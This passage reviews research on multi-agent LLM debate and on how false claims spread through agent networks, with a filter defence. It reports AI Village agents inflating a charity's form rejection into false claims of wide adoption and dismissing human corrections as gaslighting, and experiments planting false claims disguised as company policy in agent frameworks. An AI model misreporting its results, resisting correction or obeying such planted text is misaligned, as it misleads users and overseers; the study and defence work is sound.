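Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to mix models. Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal introduced an early system of this kind, ReConcile, in 2023. Models from different families discussed a question and then voted, with more confident answers counting for more. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReConcile raised scores by as much as eleven percentage points on seven reasoning tests. That figure doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of weighting the votes.

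Mixing different models has potential. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge who always sided with whichever of two models was right about whether GPT-4 had made a mistake would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. Real judges would do less well because they don't know which model is right.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether discussion uses that potential. They had 80 teams of three different open-weight models debate for three rounds, and compared each team with a majority vote on nine independent answers from the same three models. Average accuracy on four test sets was 88.4% for the debates and 89.4% for the votes. A second set of questions gave almost the same gap. Accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were, falling from 93.7% for teams of three strong models to 75.6% for teams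 of three weak ones.

The mix did help some weaker teams. In 19 combinations of team and test set, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with the vote, even though Ferreira and colleagues had picked the cases because debate did well in them. So these teams did not need a conversation to beat their best member.

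Mixing strong and weak models is riskier. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups scored between the worst and best single-model groups. When Chen and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with the weaker Mistral Small in a debate that aimed at consensus, the pair's F2 score was 75.0, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. Srivastava and colleagues found that mixed groups beat groups of identical models when the members were about equally accurate.

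Debate still takes more computation than voting when the models are different. In Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote on the same number of answers.

### Removing and rewriting answers

Estornell and Liu proposed three interventions to keep a repeated answer from outweighing the others. A program applies them between rounds, before the agents read one another's answers.

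Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question. Diversity pruning then keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that the same answer doesn't count many times. Both measure meaning with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Finally, in misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in each remaining answer and rewrites the answer with as few changes as possible.

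Refutation is the only one of the three that could correct a mistake shared by every agent. In one example, several models linked the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" to West Virginia but then confused West Virginia with Virginia. Pruning would only have selected from their wrong answers. With refutation, the model checking the answers could have corrected the mistake if it had noticed that these are two different states.

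The table shows accuracy for groups of six identical models after ten rounds. The arithmetic questions had the form *a*·*b*·*c* + *d*·*e*·*f*. All of these models are now old.

| Method (Estornell and Liu) | GPT-3.5, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 73% | 67% | 66% | 25% |
| Plain debate | 74% | 70% | 65% | 33% |
| Quality pruning only | 73% | 68% | 62% | 32% |
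| Diversity pruning only | 72% | 68% | 58% | 32% |
| Refutation only | 75% | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| All three | 79% | 75% | 66% | 48% |

On arithmetic, the whole gain came from refutation. On MMLU, the combination did better than any single intervention for GPT-3.5 and Llama but did not help Mistral.

In a separate test, models repeated a majority's answer less often after diversity pruning. But pruning lowered Mistral's accuracy on MMLU by seven points, probably because it removes repeated answers whether they are right or wrong. If five of six agents are right for the same reason, the agents may see one right answer beside one wrong one in the next round, as if the two had equal support.

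Refutation also requires many more model calls. With six agents, it can add twelve calls to a round that would otherwise need six, because each answer needs one call to find errors and another to fix them. Estornell and Liu compared their method with plain debate and a single model, but not with a vote that used as many calls.

### Hiding who said what

An agent's prompt usually labels which earlier answer is the agent's own and which came from its peers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) added the effect of these labels to their earlier model of debate. An agent still adds weight to each answer it reads, but the amount can now differ between its own answer and a peer's.

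Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 3 and its peer's a weight of 2. If each answer it reads adds 1, the weights become 4 and 3, and the agent keeps its answer 57% of the time. If the arguments are the same but the peer's answer adds 3 because of its label, the weights become 4 and 5, and the agent keeps its answer 44% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to delete the labels. Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five identical agents, each of which read one other agent's answer. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B agents that disagreed with their peer on medical questions from MMLU switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, they switched 51.2% of the time and kept their own 48.8%.

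With the labels, models favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set. In Batra and colleagues' relabelling experiment, models instead gave extra weight to text marked as their own. The direction of the bias may depend on the model or the wording of the prompt. Removing the labels should help in either case.

Anonymity takes no extra tokens, and it addresses an agent's tendency to defer to an answer because it came from a peer. But an agent can still see how many others gave an answer, and hiding names won't correct an error that all the agents share. An even split between switching and staying doesn't show good judgement either, since agents that tossed a coin would also produce it. Anonymity could also do harm if one agent is a specialist whose answers deserve more trust.

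### Weighting answers by confidence

A confident minority is sometimes right when an unsure majority is wrong. ReConcile allowed for this by weighting each agent's final vote by its stated confidence, adjusted for overconfidence. The answer with the largest total weight won (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

Two agents might give one answer with confidence 0.4 and 0.5, while a third gives another with confidence 0.95. If the scores for each answer are added, the third agent wins by 0.95 to 0.9. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lowers any score above 0.8 to 0.8, so the pair would win by 0.9 to 0.8.

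The method works only if confidence is well calibrated, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If every agent reports at least 80% confidence, the rule gives them all the same score, and the result is an ordinary majority vote. If the most confident agents are wrong, weighting makes the result worse.

Models' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing models was more likely to be right. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to actual accuracy, corrected the scores fairly reliably. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores, was less reliable, possibly because it lowered the scores too far.

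*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* instead trains models to state their confidence accurately. An agent that states a confidence of *w* receives a reward proportional to log *w* if it is right and log(1 − *w*) if it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, its average reward is highest when it states 0.7. That average is −0.61, compared with −0.93 for stating 0.95, because wrong answers are penalised much more heavily at the higher confidence. A further reward for correct answers teaches the agents to use one another's stated confidence.

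A group can also judge agents by their record instead of what they say about themselves. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), the program finds similar past debates and marks a peer's answer as high-confidence if that peer was usually right in them. This could reduce the influence of agents that share a misconception, if the same misconception misled them before. The method requires past debates with known answers. Ferreira and colleagues weighted the votes in their mixed groups by a simpler record, each model's accuracy when working alone, which increased voting's lead over debate.

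### Fewer links between agents

An agent that reads fewer peers has less text to process and sees fewer repetitions of the same answer. In CortexDebate, five different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debate for up to five rounds, and in each round the program decides which agents should read which. It gives each link a weight:

weight = credibility × reliability × intimacy ÷ self-orientation

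The terms come from a formula for trust between people. Here, credibility is an estimate of the sender's ability, based on the size of the model and of its training data. Reliability is the sender's average confidence in its own answers so far. Intimacy, despite its name, measures how much the two agents' answers have differed. Self-orientation is the number of possible exchanges that the sender has missed. (This is zero for everyone in the first round, so the program must treat that case separately to avoid dividing by zero.)

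Each agent then reads only the peers whose links have at least average weight. If four links have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the agent reads the first two peers.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, CortexDebate scored 59.3%, compared with 54.0% for the best of the other debate methods and 46.0% for a vote without debate. CortexDebate also shortened the text each agent had to read by up to 71%. The test used only 100 questions, and the vote may have scored lower partly because it had fewer answers to work with.

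Sun and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The scores are averages over eight test sets.

| Who reads whom (Sun and colleagues) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 60.5 |
| Everyone reads everyone, with the trust formula | 63.8 |
| Fewer links | 62.7 |
| Fewer links, chosen by self-confidence | 62.1 |
| Fewer links, chosen by peers' ratings | 66.7 |
| Fewer links, chosen by the trust formula | 69.4 |

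Removing links added about two points by itself, so most of the gain came from choosing the right links. Choosing them by self-confidence worked worst, which fits the evidence that models are poorly calibrated.

Giving agents fewer links doesn't prevent deference. In *The Cost of Consensus*, groups of ten identical agents conformed at high rates even when each agent read only two others. CortexDebate may avoid some of this deference because it favours links between agents that disagree. But an agent with the right answer may then see mostly objections and little support from agents that agree with it.

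### Assigned dissent and varied reasoning

A developer can also tell one agent to disagree. This addresses agreeableness and premature consensus, and it worked in Liang and colleagues' puzzle about the two circles.

But Chen and colleagues found that giving debaters fixed sides can greatly reduce accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B debated competitively on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.4% with four model calls but 47.4% with eight. Self-consistency with Qwen alone scored 90.4% and 91.4% with the same numbers of calls. In the tests on GPT-4's mistakes, competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their case.

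One safeguard is to hold a debate only when the agents' first answers differ. This saves tokens and protects correct answers they already agree on, but it leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected. The safeguard improved competitive debate in Chen and colleagues' tests, though not enough to match their collaborative version.

Srivastava and colleagues asked agents for criticism without assigning them sides. Each agent looked for errors in its own reasoning, criticised two peers, and could change its answer only if it added a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, this reduced the sycophancy rate from 0.28 to 0.13. Average accuracy across eight models was 3.7 points higher than with the usual debate prompt.

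Giving agents different personas was less successful. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and used each model's internal representations to find the most and least similar sets of three. Debates with personas were less accurate than plain debate. Nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, and more varied sets recovered only part of that loss.

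Giving the agents more varied personas did not change how often their first answers disagreed. The Zen master persona apparently changed how a model wrote more than what it concluded. Varying the randomness of the agents' output didn't help either. The models were mostly small, and adopting a persona hurt the stronger ones less.

Variety matters more in creative work, where there is no single right answer. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in groups of different models. In one set of results, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 but lowered the diversity score from 3.41 to 3.29. When each agent also had its own "cognitive lens", diversity rose to 3.91 and quality was 84.3.

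A more direct way to vary the debate is to vary the starting answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* generates more answers than it needs and starts with the set that contains the most distinct ones. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, though it requires extra model calls. But if eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, a debate among three agents would start with one right answer and two wrong ones, while a vote on all ten would have been correct. The proof that this method helps assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which seems doubtful in such a case.

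### Training on debates

Training could address the causes of false agreement within the model. Srivastava and colleagues had agents debate, then used the results to train a single model by reinforcement learning. Most of the reward was for matching the group's final answer, with smaller amounts for brevity and correct formatting.

This training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points across six models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 55.6% to 66.2%, compared with 60.8% for a three-agent debate. Once trained, the model needs only one call per question. The gains were less consistent on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. A second round of training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

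The procedure needs no answer key, so it is easy to run on new questions, but it rewards a false consensus as much as a true one. The trained models also worked alone in these tests, so the results don't show whether they would resist a bad argument from another agent. The training in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* addresses this more directly by rewarding an agent for being right after it has read the others' answers. This encourages the agent to reject bad answers and accept good ones, but it requires questions with known answers.

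### Resisting wrong answers without rejecting right ones

All of these methods can fail by making an agent resist its peers when they are right as well as when they are wrong. With the reflective prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested, agents abandoned right answers less often, but they also accepted corrections less often, and the second drop was about twice as large in percentage points. Many studies measure only one of these effects. Srivastava and colleagues' sycophancy rate, for instance, does not show how many useful corrections the agents rejected.

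In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, for a net gain of 3.6 points. A defence that halved both rates would cut the gain to 1.8 points, but it would look successful to anyone who counted only the lost right answers. A defence that halved only the harmful changes would raise the gain to 5.6 points.

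Anonymity seems to come closer to the second case. Choi and colleagues found that, for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it reduced how often agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one by 14.9%. Most of their other combinations of model and test set showed a similar imbalance.

These are relative reductions, so the net effect depends on how common each change was originally. When identical agents disagree and one of them is right, a right agent reads a wrong answer about as often as a wrong agent reads a right one. On that assumption, anonymity lowers accuracy only if agents had been more than about 4.3 times (64.3 ÷ 14.9) as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. That is unlikely here, because the agents had been copying their peer in 80% of all disagreements.

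## How does one model's hallucination become the belief of the group?

A false statement can mislead the model that wrote it before any other agent reads it. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each new piece has to fit the text so far. If the model opens with a mistake, it may go on to defend it. For example, a model that has just said that 97 is not prime might add that 97 is 7 times 13, even though it would correctly answer 91 if asked for that product separately.

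Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of questions that often led the models to give a wrong answer and then justify it with a false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so in most cases the models had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing.

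Newer models still show the pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of this effect arises because a model has little information about some topics and gets most things about them wrong. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the factor was only 1.08 to 1.71. These ratios don't show that larger models make more errors overall.

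A mistake in the prompt affects a model in much the same way whether that model or another one wrote it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations learned in training. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the prompt strengthens a model's association with the false output, just as a mention of *The Lion King* makes it more likely to name Elton John.

In a group, though, an agent can mistake copies of its own error for confirmation. If two other agents copy Agent 2's mistake about Bash, Agent 2 will read two biographies that agree with its own. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this to an informational cascade, in which people treat earlier choices as evidence and copy them without learning anything new. They argue that agreement should count as evidence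 only if the sources are independent.

### A model of how an error spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how one false claim spreads through a group of agents, using mathematics similar to that of an epidemic model. They treat an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states or relies on it, but not if the agent repeats the claim only to reject it. For example, a programming agent that writes code for the wrong version of a library has adopted the error even if it never mentions the version.

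The model uses three quantities:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
- β (beta) is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message from an agent that already has.
- δ (delta) is the probability that an agent drops the claim in the next round, whether by checking it, correcting itself or forgetting it.

A message from agent *j* fails to pass on the claim with probability 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*). Multiplying these probabilities for all the agents that *i* reads gives the chance that every message fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

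*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)).

The update rule combines this with the chance of keeping an error:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*).

The first term is the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't have the claim and picked it up.

Suppose four agents are connected in a mesh and one starts with a false claim. Let β be 0.37 and δ be 0, so no agent ever drops the claim. In the first round, each of the other three reads one message containing the claim and adopts the claim with probability 0.37.

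In the second round, each of them reads the first agent's message again, along with messages from two agents that have each adopted the claim with probability 0.37. The chance that none of the three messages persuades it is 0.63 × 0.863 × 0.863, or 0.469. An agent that had not yet adopted the claim therefore does so with probability 0.531, and each agent's probability of having adopted it after two rounds is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.531, or about 0.70.

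| Round | Chance that each of the other agents has the error | The same, if they read only the first agent | Expected share of the group in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 98% |

Most of the early spread comes from reading the first agent again, and the other agents' repetitions add to it.

Xie and colleagues define false consensus as the share of agents in error staying above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. A group can reach it even if agents occasionally recover. If each agent in the example dropped the error in 2.5% of rounds, about 97% of the group would still have it in the long run, because agents that recovered would soon pick it up again from the others. To keep the share in error below half, agents would have to drop the error in more than 46% of rounds.

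### When does a small error grow?

While few agents have the error, their attempts to pass it on rarely overlap, so the effects roughly add up. The total amount of error is then multiplied in each round by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the network. To find it, write a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. The error grows at first if

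βρ > δ.

The table shows the left-hand side for four agents with a β of 0.37.

| Who reads whom | Spectral radius ρ | βρ |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.37 |
| Star, with messages in both directions | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| Mesh | 3 | 1.11 |

In the mesh, an agent in error reaches three others and passes the error to an average of 1.11 of them. Because the recovery rate δ cannot exceed 1, recovery could not stop the error's early growth.

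The condition is a poor predictor of how errors spread in chains. A one-way chain has no feedback, so its spectral radius is always 0 and the condition predicts no growth, however readily agents copy one another. But an error at the start can still pass down every link. In one of Xie and colleagues' own tests, text planted at the start of a five-agent chain reached 92% of the agents on average.

In that test, the researchers gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The best-fitting β was 0.37 for a mesh, 0.67 for a star and 0.92 for a chain, and δ never exceeded 0.025. These numbers measure how readily agents copy text, but are weak evidence of what agents believe. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had nothing to correct, and the low δ does not show that agents rarely correct mistakes.

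The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Xie and colleagues ran five rounds, so they had only four points after the first on each curve to choose two parameters. When they fitted the model to records of real attacks, its predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codewords.

### One error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They planted it in six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The groups had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer.

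In five frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did, but this varied widely between runs. The error spread one step at a time along the chains. In the stars, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub had it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Some groups had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but these didn't reliably stop the error. When a specification, a design and a program all name the same data source, a reviewer may find them consistent, and nothing in them shows that the source is out of date.

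These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary hallucination spreads. Xie and colleagues wrote the error into the first agent's system instructions, the standing orders that models learn to follow. That agent had every reason to repeat it and none to doubt it. When they sent a false claim as a plain message instead, it rarely affected the group's final product, except on maths problems in the framework MetaGPT, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. (Disguising the claim as official policy made it far more effective.)

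In the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error spread much further from the hub than from the edge. An error planted at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks, while one planted in a worker at the edge had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The supervisor at LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next and what to do with the result, so an error from a worker can spread only if the supervisor accepts it.

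The mathematical model predicts a higher figure for the workers. With the β of 0.67 that fitted the star, the hub should adopt a worker's error with probability 67% after one round and 89% after two. The model gives every link the same β, but a supervisor evidently treats a worker's report differently from how a worker treats a supervisor's instructions.

### Why late corrections cost more

An error becomes harder to remove as other work comes to depend on it. Suppose a product manager's agent names the wrong data source. Only one sentence has to change if someone notices immediately, but by the end, the architect has designed around that source, the engineer has written code to read it, and the tester has written tests that expect its format. The tests may pass, because they contain the same mistake. An agent that then receives the correct fact has to weigh it against four documents that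 agree with one another.

Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. They counted the rounds of work that contained the error before a correction arrived, and the average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. That count almost has to rise the later the correction comes, and it doesn't measure how much work the repair took or how often the correction succeeded, so the evidence for consensus inertia is weaker than the reasoning behind it.

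The update rule shows another reason why errors are harder to correct late. Suppose a person corrects one agent in the four-agent mesh. The corrected agent has a 37% chance of picking up the error again in the next round if only one other agent still has it, and a 75% chance if all three do. Correcting one agent may therefore be enough early on, but later the correction has to reach nearly all of them at once.

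### What the model leaves out

The update rule assumes that each attempt to pass on the error succeeds or fails independently, but a message that convinces one copy of a model will probably convince the others. In the first round of the example, independent agents would all reject the error 25% of the time (0.63³). If they always reacted alike, they would all reject it 63% of the time and all accept it 37% of the time. The average number of agents accepting the error in that round would be the same, but they would be much more likely to all reject it or all accept it.

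The rule also leaves out the effect of good counter-arguments, since an agent drops the error at the same rate however many others have the right answer. In Zou's experiments, agents with correct answers to maths questions influenced the others most, which suggests that the rule is wrong on this point, at least where agents can check the answer.

Finally, the model tracks one fixed claim, which each agent either has or doesn't have. Real agents summarise, soften and exaggerate claims, so "the source may have moved" can become "the source has moved". An agent can also partly rely on a claim without stating it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases, and describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

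### When later agents correct the error

A later agent may notice an earlier agent's mistake instead of spreading it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A program split every answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score was based on the claims' similarity to reference facts and on a language model's judgement, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims were false.

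The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the 250 three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the 250 two-agent chains. To see why, Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims in each answer with the closest claims in the next one.

| What happened to the claim | Agent 1 to agent 2 | Agent 2 to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
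| The error became weaker | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| The error stayed the same | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| The error became worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| The claim disappeared | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections were far more common than errors that got worse, but some of the improvement came from leaving claims out. If an answer has ten claims and four are wrong, deleting two of the wrong ones cuts the share of errors from 40% to 25% without correcting anything. The agents also lost some correct material, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

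The hallucination score may have fallen in these chains because the last agent was a different model, rather than because it had read the earlier answers. The published averages exactly fit an order in which GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third.

A separate test with all six orders of the three models helps distinguish the effect of the exchange from the effect of which model answers last. Final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 when LLaMA answered last, and 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did, so the last model clearly mattered. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it answered first. After it read two other answers, its score was at least 0.08 lower, which is better, with almost no change in accuracy. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from the exchange.

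A second paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), found the opposite trend when one agent was compromised. Jamshidi ran groups of six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. When all the agents were honest, about 0.6% of their claims were hallucinations in both the first and last rounds. When one agent inserted false claims at the start, the rate rose in every round, from 8.2% to 14.6%.

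The next table shows how the rate varied with network shape when the groups were under attack. In a scale-free network, a few agents have many links and most have only a few. The reproduction number is an estimate of how many further adoptions each hallucinated claim leads to, and Jamshidi expected errors to die out when this number was below 1.

| Network (Jamshidi) | Hallucinated claims | Growth from first round to last | Reproduction number |
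|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | × 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Mesh | 12.6% | × 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | × 1.45 | 1.21 |

Errors spread least in the ring, where each agent has few neighbours, and most in the network with hubs, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' results for stars. But hallucinations grew by 18% in the ring even though its reproduction number was below 1, so this threshold predicted growth or decline no better than the spectral condition did for chains. New errors from the compromised agent could explain the growth.

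The rate of hallucinated claims was also higher in longer conversations (8.2% after one round, 16.1% after ten) and in larger groups (9.4% in groups of three, 15.7% in groups of twelve). Jamshidi doesn't state whether the number of compromised agents grew with the group. Some of the tables are also inconsistent, with the rate for honest groups at 0.6% in one and 1.8% in another, so small differences mean little.

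The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The errors in the chains were unintentional, and each new agent had a chance to rewrite them. In the groups of six, hallucinations accumulated only when someone had corrupted an agent or the program that checked the claims. Xie and colleagues' tracer also had a lasting source, because the first agent's instructions contained the error throughout. An error that an agent makes once seems much less likely to become the group's belief than one that an agent keeps repeating. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied this factor alone.

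### Errors that became shared history

An agent can also keep repeating an honest mistake if it saves the mistake in its memory. This has happened in the AI Village, a long-running project in which models from several companies pursue shared goals and keep memory files, which they condense when the files grow too long. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough summaries, the files keep the conclusion but lose the doubts that once went with it.

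In one incident, agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. They treated the long search and many discussions recorded in their logs as evidence that the document was real. In a later history of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 praised the agents because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

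Another false belief grew as the agents retold it. In October 2025, while trying to reduce global poverty, they built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that their tool was useful and saved a note to mention it in all future messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary by AI Digest, which runs the Village, states that the agents emailed more than 50 organisations and received no responses, perhaps because the summary doesn't count automatic replies.

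No one seems to have planned this. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many self-serving falsehoods but no case, across 16 models, in which an agent's reasoning stated an intention to lie and the agent then lied.

Agents can also act on a hallucination when all of them can see the evidence against it. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, a DeepSeek model decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message. It assigned letters to the spaces and produced a string of Es and Gs, which it read as a reference to eggs, the saboteurs' theme. The code contained no hidden message, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

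A hallucination can be easier to correct early. AI Digest reports that o4-mini, on its first day in the Village, gave the length of a story as about 4,500 words without having opened it. A staff member immediately told it to stop making things up because that would confuse the other agents.

Failure First's *verification hallucination in multi agent systems* describes a similar failure in routine record-keeping, though the only evidence is the project's own account. A file that several agents maintained listed 220 test results as ungraded, when the true number was 6,342. Each agent assumed the previous one had checked the figure, and each edit added a new "Last verified" date, so the file looked more reliable with every update even if nobody had queried the database again.

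## What stops a false statement from spreading?

Some defences check individual claims before other agents rely on them, so they can catch honest mistakes and lies in the same way. Each check compares a claim with another source, such as a database, a test result or another model's opinion, and can be no more reliable than that source.

### A filter between the agents

Xie and colleagues built a filter that reads every message before it reaches the next agent. The filter doesn't change which agents send messages to which. It records every claim made so far, where each came from, and whether the filter has confirmed it.

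Suppose a team is analysing income data, and the record holds two confirmed claims: the data file is on server A, and the report must give the average age by occupation. The architect then writes: "The data file is on server B. The report must give the average age by occupation. Column 5 holds years of education." The filter handles this message in four steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into its three claims.
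2. A small model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, compares each claim with the confirmed ones. It marks the claim about the server as contradicted, the claim about the report as supported and the claim about column 5 as unknown.
3. The treatment of the unknown claim depends on the budget. Under the low-intervention policy, the filter forwards the claim with a warning and does not confirm it. Under the balanced policy, it checks unknown claims only from agents that combine, summarise or decide. Under the strict policy, it checks them all, by looking for evidence in a knowledge base and asking GPT-4o-mini for a verdict.
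4. Because one claim is contradicted, the filter holds back the whole message. It returns the message to the architect with the rejected claim, the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. When the architect corrects the server, the filter delivers the new version.

If the architect keeps repeating the claim, the filter eventually deletes it and delivers the rest, which prevents an endless loop.

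The result depends heavily on what the record already contains. If the record had not mentioned a server, the false claim would have counted as unknown, and the low-intervention policy would have let it through with only a warning.

### How well the filter worked

Xie and colleagues tested the filter in the software frameworks MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They sent each group of agents one false claim, stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, and checked whether the group's final product relied on it. They also tested three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. AGrail judged whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checked which agent was allowed to act next.

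| Defence (Xie and colleagues) | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable, error-free run | Seconds per usable, error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Filter, low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
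| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the error out by stopping the work altogether. The filter usually let the group finish, but under the strict policy it used roughly eight times as many tokens and took roughly five times as long as runs with no defence. Those runs, from a separate test, took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds.

The headline result, that the filter kept the error out in at least 89% of runs, is an average for the low-intervention policy and includes the plain false claims, which seldom succeeded even without a defence. For the two disguised attacks alone, the three policies averaged about 86%, 90% and 93%. The filter did worst in LangGraph, where the low-intervention policy kept out only 58% of the claims disguised as company policy. Against the fake security fix in LangGraph, all three policies kept the error out in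 77% of runs, so checking more claims made no difference.

Self-reflection stopped a disguised claim in under 1% of runs in LangGraph and in 19% in MetaGPT, its best result. An agent that has accepted a supposed company policy will probably accept it again when it rereads its own message.

Detecting an error was not enough to stop it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the ability to hold messages back, only 3% of final products were free of the error, about the same as with no defence. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40% were free of it, though this varied greatly between runs.

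The filter seems to work by making each message less likely to pass on the error. With the low-intervention policy in LangGraph, the estimated chance of a message passing it on fell from 42% to 7%, and the share of agents in error at the end fell from 80% to 18%. The estimated rate at which agents dropped the error did not rise. The growth condition in the study's model implies that the error would still have spread at first, but more slowly.

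### When the checker or the record is wrong

The filter adds every claim it marks as supported to the confirmed record. A false claim in the record is worse than an ordinary missed error, because the filter will then approve later claims that agree with it and reject corrections as contradictions. An outdated entry would cause the same problem. If the data really had moved to server B, the filter would have blocked the architect's correct message.

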